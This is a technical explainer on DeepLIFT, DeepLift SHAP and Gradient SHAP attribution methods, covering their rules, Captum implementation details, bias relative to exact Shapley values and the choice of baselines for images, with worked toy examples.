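The ratio Δoutput/Δinput is undefined if a unit has the same input in both runs. As Δinput shrinks, the ratio approaches the derivative, so Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using the gradient instead when Δinput is near zero. Captum does this when the absolute value of Δinput is below 10⁻¹⁰.

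The multiplier for an unchanged unit matters because the changes feeding into it can be large and cancel out. One example is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1). The ReLU's input is 1 in both runs, and the gradient there is also 1. Using that gradient as the multiplier gives scores of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, which in this case are the exact Shapley values. A multiplier of zero would give both inputs a score of 0, which keeps the total correct but hides both effects. Chen, Lundberg and Lee do use zero when they divide by differences at the points where separate models connect.

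The threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ looks too small for 32-bit arithmetic, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Rounding error alone can make two inputs that should be equal differ by more than the threshold. With a smooth function such as a sigmoid, the software then divides one rounding error by another and may get a poor estimate of the slope. Captum's source documentation suggests adjusting the threshold, `eps`, to the model's precision. DeepLift accepts `eps` as an argument but DeepLiftShap does not, so a DeepLiftShap user has to set the object's `eps` attribute after creating it.

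### Max-pooling and products

Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a layer, so DeepLift needs a rule for choosing which input to credit. *Not Just a Black Box* assigns the whole change to the position that holds the maximum in the image. This can fail when the baseline's maximum is larger. Suppose a window has the values (5, 1) in the baseline and (0, 1) in the image. The maximum falls from 5 to 1 because the first value dropped, but the rule credits the second position, which has not changed, so it divides an output change of −4 by an input change of zero.

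A year later Shrikumar and colleagues listed max operations as an open question, and the digit classifier in their experiments had no pooling layers. Captum now compares the two maxima and assigns the attribution to the position of the larger one, whether in the image or the baseline. In the example, the first position gets −4, the correct value. The division is also safe, because the value at that position must have changed if the maximum did.

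Products need their own rule when both factors vary, as they do in attention layers and in gates that multiply one set of features by another. If a and b have the baseline values a₀ and b₀, the change in their product splits exactly into two parts:

$$ab - a_0b_0 = \Delta a\,\frac{b + b_0}{2} + \Delta b\,\frac{a + a_0}{2}$$

Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's two values. Multiplying it by the factor's change gives the exact Shapley value for a game with two players. If a goes from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, of which a gets 6 and b gets 4. Using gradients at the image instead would give 8 and 6, a total that is 4 too high. *Not Just a Black Box* already contains this rule, and Captum applies a version of it to matrix multiplication.

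Captum also uses a two-player Shapley split for the elementwise maximum of two arrays. If the image values are (3, 2) and the baseline values are (0, 1), this rule gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, while the max-pooling rule gives 2 and 0 for the same values. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore get different maps, depending on which operation the programmer chose. Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their extension of DeepLIFT does not guarantee implementation invariance, the property that would rule this out.

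### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule divides the change in a nonlinearity's output among its inputs in proportion to their weighted changes, treating positive and negative changes together. For example, min(x₁, x₂) can be written with a ReLU as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With a baseline of zero, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, to deal with this. It separates the input change into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. For a nonlinearity f with baseline input x⁰, the positive part receives

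$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

and the negative part receives the corresponding average. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, one for all the upward pushes and one for all the downward pushes. On the min function, each input now gets half the credit, which matches the Shapley value. The toy network's map would not change, because every difference in it is zero or positive.

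Chen, Lundberg and Lee describe Rescale and RevealCancel as versions of one approximation, which sorts a nonlinearity's inputs into K groups, computes exact Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's value linearly among its members. Rescale uses one group and RevealCancel uses two. More groups are possible, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with K.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In each of 1,000 images, they erased up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), choosing those that most favoured the original digit over a target digit, and measured how far the network's log-odds moved towards the target. RevealCancel did better than integrated gradients and the other methods they compared, and using Rescale on various layers made the results worse. But on DNA sequences, where Rescale suppressed noise from units that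 had not fired, a mixture of the two rules was less noisy than RevealCancel alone. Small digits on a black background are also very different from photographs, so RevealCancel's advantage may not carry over to them.

Most users cannot choose between the Rescale and RevealCancel rules. Captum supports only Rescale, although its documentation lists RevealCancel as planned for a later release, and shap's DeepExplainer has no setting for the rule. According to a copy of its README on GitLink, the original library, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, offers both, but this version was tested with TensorFlow 1.14.0, released in 2019. For R users, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes both rules and treats the choice between them as a setting.

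### Averaging over the pool

For a pool of m baselines, the DeepLift SHAP score of pixel i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} m_i^{(k)}\,\bigl(x_i - x'^{(k)}_i\bigr)$$

where m_i^(k) is the multiplier from pixel i to the output when the baseline is number k. Captum computes this directly. It copies each image once for every baseline, pairs the copies with the whole pool, runs DeepLIFT on all the pairs and takes the mean for each image. It refuses a pool with only one baseline and refers the user to plain DeepLift.

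Averaging the baselines first gives a different answer, as it does with exact Shapley values. The original Deep SHAP ran DeepLIFT once with the average baseline, which here is (1, 0). This gives attributions of (0.667, 1.333), and the value for x₁ is twice the correct average.

Once the pool is fixed, the calculation is deterministic. With A and B in the pool, DeepLift SHAP returns (0.333, 1.667) every time. It uses each baseline exactly once, whereas Gradient SHAP can miss a baseline or draw it several times. To give one baseline more weight, a user has to put extra copies of it in the pool.

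The map still depends on chance if the pool is chosen at random. Two independent draws from the toy distribution will both be A a quarter of the time and both be B another quarter. The resulting maps are (0.667, 1.333) and (0, 2), and rerunning with the same pool would give the same map each time. Identical maps from two runs are therefore weak evidence that a DeepLift SHAP map is stable. Captum also accepts a function that generates the pool, and if that function picks images at random, the map can change from call to call.

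The price of using every baseline is that the cost grows with the number of images times the number of baselines. Eight images and 100 baselines make 800 pairs, and Captum sends both members of each pair through the network, or 1,600 images in all. Gradient SHAP with 200 draws for each of the eight images processes the same number. But with a pool of 10,000 baselines, DeepLift SHAP would process 160,000 images, while the cost of Gradient SHAP would hardly change. (The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* from Captum gives the number of samples for DeepLift SHAP as steps times examples. This is apparently a slip, since the method has no steps.)

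Captum also expands all the pairs at once, so a large pool can easily exhaust a graphics card's memory. Splitting the pool into equal parts of at least two baselines each and averaging their maps gives the same map, up to rounding.

### What a large convergence delta means

Captum returns a convergence delta for each pair of image and baseline. The delta is the sum of the scores minus the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline. Each pair should satisfy completeness by itself, so every delta should be zero apart from rounding error, regardless of the number of baselines. In Gradient SHAP, by contrast, a single draw can have a large delta even when nothing is wrong.

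A large delta usually means that the software has no rule for some operation in the network and used the operation's ordinary gradient instead. Suppose this happened to the second ReLU in the toy network, whose gradient at the image is 1. With baseline A, the correct multiplier is 2/3. Using 1 instead makes the scores (1, 2), which add up to 3 although the output rises by only 2, so the delta is 1. With baseline B, the correct multiplier is 1, so the delta is 0. The final map is (0.5, 2) instead of (0.333, 1.667). A pool of a thousand baselines, half A and half B, would give the same wrong map.

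The individual deltas are therefore worth checking before averaging them. Captum lists them by image and then by baseline, so the failing pairs are easy to find. Small, scattered failures may have a numerical cause, such as low-precision arithmetic or the division of very small differences. Rerunning in 64-bit precision should shrink a numerical error but won't change an error caused by a missing rule. The shap library has a comparable check, `check_additivity`, which its documentation shows as on by default. Turning it off to get past an error removes the main warning that a map is wrong.

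A delta of zero does not show that the credit went to the right pixels. For example, both ways of handling a maximum give the correct total.

### Operations without a rule

For a long time, Captum's DeepLIFT could apply its rules only to modules, the building blocks that PyTorch programmers declare when they define a network. The nonlinear modules with a rule are ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus, softmax and max-pooling. If the network's code called ReLU as a plain function instead, DeepLIFT did not detect it and used its ordinary gradient.

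Captum's source code of June 2026 also intercepts many function calls. It has rules for functional versions of the listed operations and for exponentials, squares, reciprocal square roots, clamping, multiplication, division, maxima, minima and matrix multiplication. Piwheels' *captum* page dates version 0.8.0 to March 2025 and version 0.9.0 to April 2026, but these dates do not show which version first included the rules. An installed version has them if its `deep_lift.py` file contains a class called `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`. Without that class, function calls get ordinary gradients.

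Even the new list leaves out operations that are common in image networks, such as SiLU (the nonlinearity in the EfficientNet family) and ReLU6 (used in MobileNetV2). Captum gives no warning when a network contains an unlisted operation.

Transformers have more of these gaps. Their attention layers multiply varying quantities and apply a softmax, which the new rules can handle if the code performs each step separately. But the list has no rule for PyTorch's fused attention function, which does all of this in one call, or for PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input. A standard vision transformer can therefore still fail the completeness check.

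The way Captum pairs the two runs causes a subtler problem. Its functional rules treat the first half of an array as coming from the images and the second half as coming from the baselines, but the code checks only that the first dimension is even. If a network rearranges its data so that image patches lie along the first dimension, Captum skips the rule when the number of patches is odd and may compare one half of the patches with the other when it is even.

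Reused modules are a more common obstacle, but Captum raises an error for this one. Each module stores its inputs and outputs for the backward pass and deletes them after use. If the network calls the same ReLU module twice, the second call overwrites the stored values. The backward pass uses and deletes these values for one call, then fails because none are left for the other. The ResNet classes in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, reuse a single ReLU in each block. Declaring a separate ReLU for each call fixes the problem without changing the network's predictions, because a ReLU has no weights.

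The network must also be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout switches off different random units for the image and the baseline, and batch normalisation mixes information across the batch, so the differences between the two runs would not come only from the pixels. SHAP's documentation gives the same warning for DeepExplainer, which works with TensorFlow and PyTorch models, but doesn't list the operations DeepExplainer supports. According to a comment in Captum's source, Captum's rule for products follows DeepExplainer's, so DeepExplainer has a rule for products at least. For an unfamiliar network, the additivity check is the practical way to test whether its operations are handled correctly.

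### Explaining the score before the softmax

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which converts the class scores into probabilities, or in a sigmoid if there are only two classes. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before this last step. *Not Just a Black Box* illustrates the reason with a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have a baseline of zero. If x₁ is 100 and x₂ is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is the same and each gets only 0.25, although x₁ adds as much to the sum as before. When the sum is explained instead of the sigmoid's output, x₁ gets a score of 100 in both cases.

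Attributions computed from the scores before a softmax give credit to a feature that raises every class's score equally, even though it does not affect the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all the classes.

Captum users have another reason to stop before the softmax. When the softmax is a module, the rule compares each class's probability only with that class's own score. If the score for "cat" stays the same while the score for "dog" falls, the probability of "cat" rises, but the pixel scores for "cat" sum to zero. The convergence delta then equals the whole change in probability with its sign reversed, even though Captum lists softmax as a supported module.

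## How far the two averages lie from exact Shapley values

Even with unlimited computing time, Gradient SHAP and DeepLift SHAP give different maps for the toy network, and neither map is exact.

| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact random-baseline Shapley values | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| DeepLift SHAP | 0.333 | 1.667 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP, after very many draws | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

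Gradient SHAP gives x₁ twice its exact Shapley value, and DeepLift SHAP gives it a third more than the exact value. A completeness check can't detect either error, because the scores in each of the three maps add up to 2. Taking more samples can't remove the errors.

### Where the gap comes from

With baseline B, all three calculations give (0, 2), so the whole gap comes from baseline A. For baseline A, the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5), while integrated gradients gives (1, 1) and DeepLIFT gives (0.667, 1.333).

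Baseline A and the image (2, 2) are opposite corners of a square. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the Shapley value follows the edges of such a square, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Along an edge, one pixel changes while the other stays at 0 or 2. Pixel x₂ adds 1 to the output if x₁ is 0 and 2 if x₁ is 2, which averages to 1.5. This is more credit than x₂ gets from integrated gradients because, on the edge where x₁ is already 2, the output starts rising as soon as x₂ leaves 0. On the diagonal, x₁ is still below 1 during the first half of x₂'s rise, so x₂ gets no credit for that half.

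DeepLIFT goes wrong at the second ReLU. The first ReLU has only one input, so there is nothing to divide. The second receives a change of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, and the Rescale rule divides its output change of 2 in the same proportion. But this ReLU's input starts at −1, so the change from x₁ alone only raises it to zero and the output stays at zero, while the change from x₂ alone raises it above zero. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders in which the changes can be added gives the exact scores, 0.5 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂.

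Computing exact Shapley values at every unit would therefore give exact scores for the toy network, but not for deep networks in general. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with x₁x₂x₃, where each input rises from 0 to 1 and the exact scores are 1/3 each. If the network computes x₁x₂ first and then multiplies by x₃, half the credit goes to x₃ and half to the product x₁x₂, so x₁ and x₂ get a quarter each. If it computes x₂x₃ first, x₁ gets the half instead.

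Integrated gradients gives the exact Shapley values for this product but was less accurate than DeepLIFT on the toy network, so neither method is always closer.

### When the methods agree

In a linear network the gradient is the same everywhere, and DeepLIFT's multipliers equal that gradient. Both methods therefore calculate a pixel's attribution as its weight times its difference from the baseline, which is the pixel's exact Shapley value.

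Integrated gradients is also exact for any additive function, meaning a sum of separate functions of single pixels (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*). Changing a pixel in such a function changes the output by the same amount whatever the values of the other pixels, so the path does not affect the attributions. DeepLIFT is also exact if the network computes each pixel's term in its own chain of units.

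Feng and colleagues also prove that integrated gradients is exact for products of distinct pixels, with any baseline. The reason is easiest to see from another way of writing the Shapley value, which Chen and colleagues describe. Pick a number q at random between 0 and 1, switch on each of the other pixels with probability q, and record how much the output changes when pixel i is switched on. The average of these changes is the Shapley value. A particular set of k other pixels comes up with probability

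$$\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-1-k}\,dq = \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}$$

which is exactly the weight in the Shapley formula. For a given q, the average of all these hybrid images is the interpolated image at path position α = q. The Shapley value averages the network's response over the hybrids, while integrated gradients takes the response at the average hybrid. If the function is linear in each pixel separately, as a product of distinct pixels is, the two are the same. Squares, ReLUs and maxima break the equality.

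| Function | Baseline → image | Exact | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 2) → (3, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| x₁²x₂ | (0, 0) → (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/2) or (3/4, 1/4) |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) → (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) or (2, 1) |

DeepLIFT gives two results for x₁²x₂ because a network can compute it as (x₁x₁)x₂ or as x₁(x₁x₂). For the maximum, the first result comes from crediting only the larger input, as in max-pooling, and the second comes from treating the two inputs as players in a Shapley game.

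The methods also converge when the baseline is very close to the image. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists as a known result that the Rescale rule agrees with integrated gradients for small input changes. In a ReLU network, all the methods are exact if no ReLU switches on or off anywhere between the two images or on any of their hybrids. Two different photographs will almost never meet this condition.

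### What the two assumptions are for

Captum's two conditions for Gradient SHAP are that the features are independent and that the model behaves linearly between the baseline and the input. The same conditions appear in research papers such as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

Independence is needed only to turn the conditional version that Lundberg and Lee started from into the random-baseline version, so anyone who starts with the random-baseline version doesn't need it. Independence also doesn't remove the bias. Both methods are still wrong with the toy baselines, where x₂ is always 0 and therefore independent of x₁.

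For images, the strict conditional version would often be useless. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose feature values occur nowhere else in the data. Learning any one of these values identifies the input, so the first feature in the order gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score, so the map of such an image would be a uniform grey.

The bias depends on the linearity assumption. If the network is linear between the baseline and the image, and on their hybrids, then the gradient at any point on the path, multiplied by the difference between image and baseline, gives the exact Shapley value. Linearity is sufficient but not necessary for zero bias, as the product x₁x₂ shows.

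Captum's documentation uses the phrase "linear explanation model", which is easy to misread. In Lundberg and Lee's terminology, the explanation model is the formula that adds up the scores of the pixels that are present. This formula is always linear, even when the scores are exact Shapley values of a very nonlinear network. The requirement that can fail is that the network itself be linear.

### What researchers have measured

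Measuring the bias requires exact Shapley values, which are rarely available for neural networks. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that researchers have therefore tested estimators on tiny networks or on other types of model.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is of the second kind. It measures squared errors against exact baseline Shapley values, but for sampling estimators on tree models with 10, 79 and 280 features, so its numbers don't apply to Gradient SHAP or DeepLift SHAP. For deep networks, they say only that DeepLIFT has a higher bias than two alternatives, citing the papers that introduced them. Neither alternative is much use for an ordinary image classifier. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation needs between n and n² model evaluations for n features, or between 50,176 and about 2.5 billion for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. ShapNets requires a special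 architecture whose units typically have only two to four inputs.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee give indirect evidence on images. Their model recognised handwritten zeros from the MNIST dataset by feeding features from a convolutional network into boosted decision trees. They explained the model with their extension of DeepLIFT, erased the 10% of pixels with the most positive or most negative scores, and measured the change in the prediction. Their method did about as well as IME, an unbiased sampling estimator, in a small fraction of the time. This is encouraging, but the test depends on which pixels rank highest, not on the sizes of their scores. In the toy network, x₂ ranks first in all three maps, so erasing the top pixel could not distinguish them.

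For high-stakes decisions, Chen, Lundberg and Lee themselves suggest running an axiomatic method to completion or using an interpretable model instead.

Feng and colleagues compared integrated gradients with Baseline Shapley on simulated data, using 100 inputs to small ReLU networks trained on 10,000 samples. For an additive target function, the two methods should have agreed, but they differed slightly because the trained network only approximated the target. The differences were larger when the target included interactions between input variables, though Feng and colleagues judged them "not excessively big". They show histograms instead of summary figures. Their networks had only five or eight input variables, so it would be risky to extrapolate to a deep image classifier.

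Recent work has improved the situation somewhat. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) includes a vision transformer among its test cases and computes the exact values by evaluating every subset of features. This is feasible only with few features, so the features must be large image regions rather than single pixels. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) compares two learned estimators on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, but judges their accuracy by how well keeping the top-scoring half of the features preserves the correct classification, or removing that half destroys it.

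The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues seems the most promising for measuring bias, because it computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds without listing every subset. It groups the subsets by which features they include or exclude, bounds the feature's marginal contribution within each group, and splits the groups until the bounds are tight enough. For x₁ in the toy network with baseline A, the marginal contribution is 0 or 1, so the bounds before any split can be no tighter than 0 and 1. Splitting on whether x₂ is present gives two groups of weight 1/2, one with a contribution of 0 and the other with 1, so both bounds equal 0.5. The method handles far larger problems than earlier exact methods on both tabular and image benchmarks, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

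Measuring the bias on every pixel of a full-size photograph is therefore probably infeasible for now. A user can still run a coarser check by dividing the image into, say, 16 squares and comparing each square's exact Shapley value with the sum of its pixel scores. Computing the exact values takes 65,536 hybrid images per baseline.

Grouping pixels changes the exact Shapley values. In the x₁x₂x₃ example, the separate scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2/3, but the pair scores 1/2 when treated as one feature. Integrated gradients gives the pair 2/3 in both cases, so a comparison using grouped pixels would show an error even though the pixel scores are exact.

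### Images unlike anything in the training data

The exact Shapley value is itself an imperfect standard because it depends on the network's output for hybrid images, such as a dog with thousands of scattered pixels taken from a picture of a bus. The network was never trained on images like these, so its output for them may be more or less arbitrary.

Integrated gradients avoids such hybrids, but this helps Gradient SHAP less when the baselines are photographs, because its interpolated images then look like double exposures. DeepLift SHAP runs the network only on the image and the baselines, so with real photographs it never uses an artificial image. But it still depends on an assumption about the effect each pixel would have had alone, which the Rescale rule supplies without testing it.

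The usual reply is that an attribution map should describe the function the network computes rather than the data. Conditional Shapley values avoid unrealistic inputs, but they also credit features that the model ignores. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditional values give body mass index a high score in a mortality model that does not use it, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. Random-baseline Shapley values give an unused feature exactly zero because they break the correlations in the data.

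This reply is convincing if we want to know whether a network uses a particular feature at all, but weaker if we want to know how much each part of a photograph mattered. Suppose a second network matches the toy network on A, B and the image, but outputs 0 instead of 1 for the hybrid (0, 2). With baseline A, the exact scores change from (0.5, 1.5) to (1, 1). If (0, 2) never occurs in practice, the two networks behave identically in use but have different explanations. Someone could exploit this to hide what a network relies on, and Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that adversaries can produce arbitrary attribution maps while hardly changing the predictions.

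One way around the problem is to train the network with randomly missing features, so that incomplete inputs resemble its training data. Chen and colleagues discuss this approach for estimating conditional Shapley values and point out that its main drawback is that it can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

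## Which images to use as baselines

The choice of baselines for a trained network determines what the map explains, which is the difference between the output for the image and the average output over the baselines. Two maps of the same image can therefore differ and both be correct. Suppose a network's score for "fireboat" is 12 on a photo of a fireboat, 1 on a black image and 8 on average over photos of other boats. With the black baseline, the map divides up 11 points, and the hull probably gets a good share. With the other boats as baselines, it divides up only 4, and most of them should go to the water jets, since the other boats have hulls too.

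A common recommendation is to pick a baseline with an output near zero, which goes back to Sundararajan and colleagues. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue this in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, using the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. Their example doesn't quite work, because the function has only one input, and completeness gives that input the same score from all three baselines. The toy network is a better example, because its output is zero for both A and B, but the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5) with A and (0, 2) with B.

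A baseline with an output near zero is also harder to find than one might expect. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran an image classifier on several of the usual blank or scrambled images and found that it confidently predicted a class for most of them. A network may have learned to associate even a plain grey rectangle with something. It is therefore worth checking the network's output for the class in question on each baseline, which takes one forward pass per baseline.

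### What each kind of baseline shows

| Baselines | What the image is compared with | What the map tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another constant colour | A blank image | Pixels of that colour |
| Blurred copy | The same scene without fine detail | Smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Static | Little in particular, but the comparison is artificial |
| Gaussian noise around the image | Corrupted copies of the image | Steady, linear effects |
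| Random training images | A typical image in the dataset | Whatever is typical of the dataset |
| Images of one other class | That class | Whatever the two classes share |

A black image is the traditional baseline for integrated gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, along the path from baseline to image. The output for the correct class rises near the baseline and then stays almost flat, so with a black baseline, most of the map comes from gradients at very dark copies of the photo. Sarpong and Commey warn that the first part of a path from a zero baseline lies outside the training data, where training did not constrain the gradients.

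A baseline of zeros isn't always black. Many networks take images with the dataset's average colour subtracted, and for them an array of zeros is a uniform image of that colour, a greyish brown.

To ensure that no pixel matches its baseline, Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the valid image farthest from the photo as a baseline. It sets every pixel value to the minimum or the maximum, whichever is further away. This produces a crude negative of the photo. A person could often still recognise the object in it, so it represents missing information poorly.

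A blurred copy of the input image loses detail but keeps the layout. It suits questions about texture or lettering, but a clear sky looks almost the same after blurring, so the sky gets attributions close to zero even if the network relies on it. The user also has to choose the width of the blur.

Uniform noise draws every pixel value separately from the valid range. No photograph looks like this, and the network's average output on such images may be fairly arbitrary.

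Gaussian noise centred on zero again gives baselines of pure noise. Sturmfels and colleagues centre it on the photo instead, so the baselines are corrupted copies of the photo. The difference between image and baseline is then the noise, which has the same typical size at every pixel except those near the ends of the valid range. In a linear network, the noise averages out and every score tends to zero. In a smooth nonlinear network, small noise with standard deviation σ gives each pixel a score of approximately −σ²/2 times the second derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. The map therefore shows the output's curvature, which people rarely want to know.

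Erion and colleagues use random training images as baselines, averaging over a dataset to represent not knowing a pixel's value. The scores then depend on which images are in the dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so hardly any of the baselines show the same class as the image being explained, and the comparison is roughly between that class and all the others. In a medical dataset where half the scans show the disease, half the baselines show it too. If the model outputs 1 for diseased scans and 0 for healthy ones, the scores for a diseased scan sum to 0.5, whereas they would sum to 1 if all the baselines were healthy scans.

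Drawing baselines from only one other class narrows the question, for example to why the network chose "fireboat" and not "ferry". It then makes sense to explain the difference between the two class scores. But a random ferry photo also has different water, sky and camera angle, and these differences receive attribution too. *GANMEX* therefore uses a generative network to produce baselines for one-against-one comparisons. Similarly, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes generating a healthy version of a patient's data as the baseline. It compares this with uniform noise and with 50 random training samples, and extends the method to a set of healthy versions.

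Generated baselines can make attribution maps look misleadingly tidy. If the generator changes only a lesion, every other pixel matches its baseline and scores zero, even if the classifier wrongly relies on it. The generator, rather than the classifier, then determines the edges of the highlighted area.

*FRInGe* (2026) instead defines the absence of information by the network's output, as the state in which all classes are equally probable. This avoids the problem of a network confidently classifying a blank image. However, many different images could produce equal class probabilities, just as many could produce outputs near zero.

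### Pixels that match the baseline

Multiplying by the difference between image and baseline gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in both. In the toy network, x₁ therefore gets a score of zero with baseline B, even though changing x₁ to 0 would lower the output from 2 to 1.

This blind spot can hide the feature that someone is looking for. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on a version of MNIST with a patch in the top left corner whose brightness, 255 × y/9, reveals the digit y. The network reached over 99% accuracy and relied heavily on the patch. The patch is black for the digit 0, so with a black baseline it would score zero in every picture of a 0. Only the strokes of the digit could receive any attribution, and the map would look reasonable. Expected gradients with training images as baselines did highlight the patch, which is possible even for a 0 because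 only about one training image in ten has a black patch.

Averaging over varied baselines shrinks the blind spot but may not remove it. In the toy network, if a fraction p of the baselines are A and the rest are B, the exact score of x₁ is p/2, which is only 0.05 when one baseline in ten is A. A pixel that is dark in both the photo and nearly all the baselines has the same problem.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel when averaged across baselines. For example, a pixel might be halfway between black (0) and white (1), with half the baselines black and half white. If the output is the pixel's value, the baselines give scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero even though neither baseline matches the pixel. Zero is correct here because the output for a mid-grey pixel equals the average output over the baselines. If the output is instead 1 for mid-grey and 0 for black and white,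 every baseline gives a score of 1, so the average is also 1.

Multiplying by the difference can also give extra credit to pixels of unusual colour. On the same scale, uniform noise differs from a black or white pixel by 0.5 on average, but from a mid-grey pixel by only 0.25. With photographs as baselines, the largest differences are at pixels whose colours are rare at that position in the dataset. In a linear network the extra credit is correct, because replacing such a pixel changes the output more. In a deep network, however, the gradient at a single pixel is often noisy, and a large difference magnifies the noise along with any real effect. An orange buoy on grey water may stand out in the attribution map even if the network makes little use of it.

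With a black baseline, the difference between the photo and the baseline is the photo itself, so its outlines can show in the attribution map whatever the gradients are. This may partly explain why some attribution maps hardly change when random numbers replace all the network's weights, a result that *GANMEX* attributes to constant baselines.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that expected gradients often overrates irrelevant background when the baselines are training images. This is plausible, because a random photo differs from the image almost everywhere, including in the background. But its evidence is an example map, and nobody can tell by looking at a map whether the network ignores the background. On the altered MNIST, a simple edge detector's output looked more sensible than the map that correctly showed the patch.

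### Noise tensors and background datasets

The documentation of the two main libraries, Captum and SHAP, suggests different baselines. In Captum's example for GradientShap, the baseline pool is 20 arrays of Gaussian noise centred on zero. The input images are noise too, so the example is clearly only meant to show how to call the function, but people copy examples. Captum's example for *DeepLiftShap* passes no baselines, although the method needs a pool of them. In SHAP's documentation, the baselines are instead a background dataset "for integrating out features".

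Someone who copies the Captum example gets a map that explains why the network's output for a photo differs from its average output on random noise. A shap user who uses a sample of training images as baselines gets a map that explains why it differs from the average output on the dataset. Both could call their results SHAP values for the same network and photo, but drawing more baselines would not make the two maps match.

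Captum's *TorchVision Interpret*, a tutorial on image classifiers, uses two baselines, an array of zeros and the image itself. GradientShap draws the image as the baseline in about half of the 50 draws. In those draws, the difference between the image and the baseline is zero except for the tiny amount of noise the tutorial adds, so they contribute practically nothing. The map therefore approximates integrated gradients with a zero baseline, with every score halved. The ranking of the pixels is the same, but including the image adds no information and leaves only about 25 useful draws.

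### Image experiments from 2019 to 2021

The paper that introduced expected gradients offers little evidence about which baselines work best for images. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients by eye, on ImageNet with Inception V4. They used a black baseline for integrated gradients and 200 samples for each method. Integrated gradients failed to highlight black pixels, which was predictable from the formula.

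Erion and colleagues ran their numerical comparison on synthetic tables of 60 features, not images. They used 18 metrics, each of which measured the effect on the model of masking features in order of importance. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by small margins such as 3.73 to 3.67. The reported p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses. It overstates the evidence because the metrics were not independent, since all of them were computed from the same attributions on the same dataset. Erion and colleagues also ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these tested whether penalising attributions during training makes a network more robust and did not compare baselines.

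Sturmfels and colleagues ran a more useful test in 2020. They took 1,000 images that Inception V4 classified correctly and made maps with each type of baseline, using 500 samples per map. They then removed the highest-scoring pixels in steps and recorded how far the score for the true class fell. To remove a pixel, they replaced it with either a mean value or its value in a blurred copy. They used random rankings as a control.

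Sturmfels and colleagues found that training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did about as well when the test removed pixels by blurring. They reported their results as curves, without summary numbers, and did not name a best baseline. They also noted that 500 samples may be enough for a constant baseline but not for a distribution, and that they had chosen the widths of the blur and the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily.

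In a second test, they removed a box around each map's centre of mass, because neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a single removed pixel contained. All the baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise. They attribute this to the object usually being in the middle of the photo, where a random map's centre of mass also falls.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

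More recent comparisons show that the best baseline depends on the attribution method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests three single baselines on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. The measure, DiffID, combines a test that removes important pixels with one that restores them. Higher values are better.

| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
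|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

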